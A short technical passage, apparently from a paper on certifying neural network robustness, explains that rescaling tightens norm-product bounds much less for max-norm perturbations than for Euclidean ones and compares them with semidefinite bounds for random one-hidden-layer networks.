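Rescaling helps much less for max-norm perturbations. The best rescaled norm product for one hidden layer is the sum of the 1-norms of the vectors uᵢwᵢ, which can be computed without a search but ignores all cancellation between neurons. For the random networks of n neurons and d inputs in the section on largest outputs, this sum is nd, which exceeds the semidefinite bound by a factor that grows with n and d. In the 2022 experiments with 256 neurons, the plain norm product was 1.9 times the semidefinite bound for Euclidean perturbations and 6.3 times for max-norm ones.
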